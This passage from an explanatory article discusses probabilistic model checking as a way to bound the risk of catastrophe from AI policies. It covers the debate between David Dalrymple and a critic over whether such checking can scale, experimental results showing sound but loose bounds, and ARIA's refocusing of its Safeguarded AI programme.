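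Marzari and colleagues list several problems without good solutions. If a network has internal memory, a verifier lacks information about which memory states can occur, so it may report failures that could never happen. Rare failures over long runs are also difficult, because worst-case methods tend to either miss or exaggerate them.

### Can model checking scale to the real world?

These limits are at the centre of a dispute over a well-known safety plan. In August 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, published *A list of core AI safety problems* with his proposed solutions. He wanted to check powerful AI policies against a mathematical model of the world before anyone used them. He argued that probabilistic model checking could give guaranteed limits on the probability of a catastrophe, although nobody could prove that one would never happen by bad luck.

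A reader objected that this could not work even in principle, because a model of the world would have too many states and actions. A tool like Gross and Spieker's, which builds the Markov chain state by state, would either run out of time before reaching every state or have to group states, and then its result would depend on the quality of the grouping.

Dalrymple agreed with much of this. He did not expect existing methods to scale, and thought AI systems would have to learn the groupings and help find the proofs. But he argued that a grouping can give a sound bound in finite time even for a model with a continuum of states, and pointed to interval methods like Bacci and Parker's. If a poor grouping makes the bound too loose to justify using the policy, the policy stays unused, which is disappointing but not dangerous.

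The experiments support Dalrymple on soundness. Even the 62% bound for the car was correct. They support the critic on scale, since the tested systems have a handful of variables or a few blocks and tiles, and many of the bounds were already too loose to be useful. Tighter bounds would not help if the model of the world leaves something out, because a bound is sound only for the model from which it was computed. Dalrymple himself considered the framework for building such models the hard part.

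Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA based on these ideas. It was to fund a team to develop the machine learning needed for the checking process. ARIA stopped selecting the team in November 2025, shortly before applications closed, because the programme's leaders had come to expect that ordinary progress in frontier AI would soon supply many of the same capabilities (ARIA, 2025). Moon and Varshney's machine-written proofs are a small example of those capabilities.

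The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools for assurance and on applying them to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. The change did not settle the dispute, because ARIA made it in response to the speed of AI progress rather than a finding about whether the bounds were tight enough, and also because software is much easier to model than the world.
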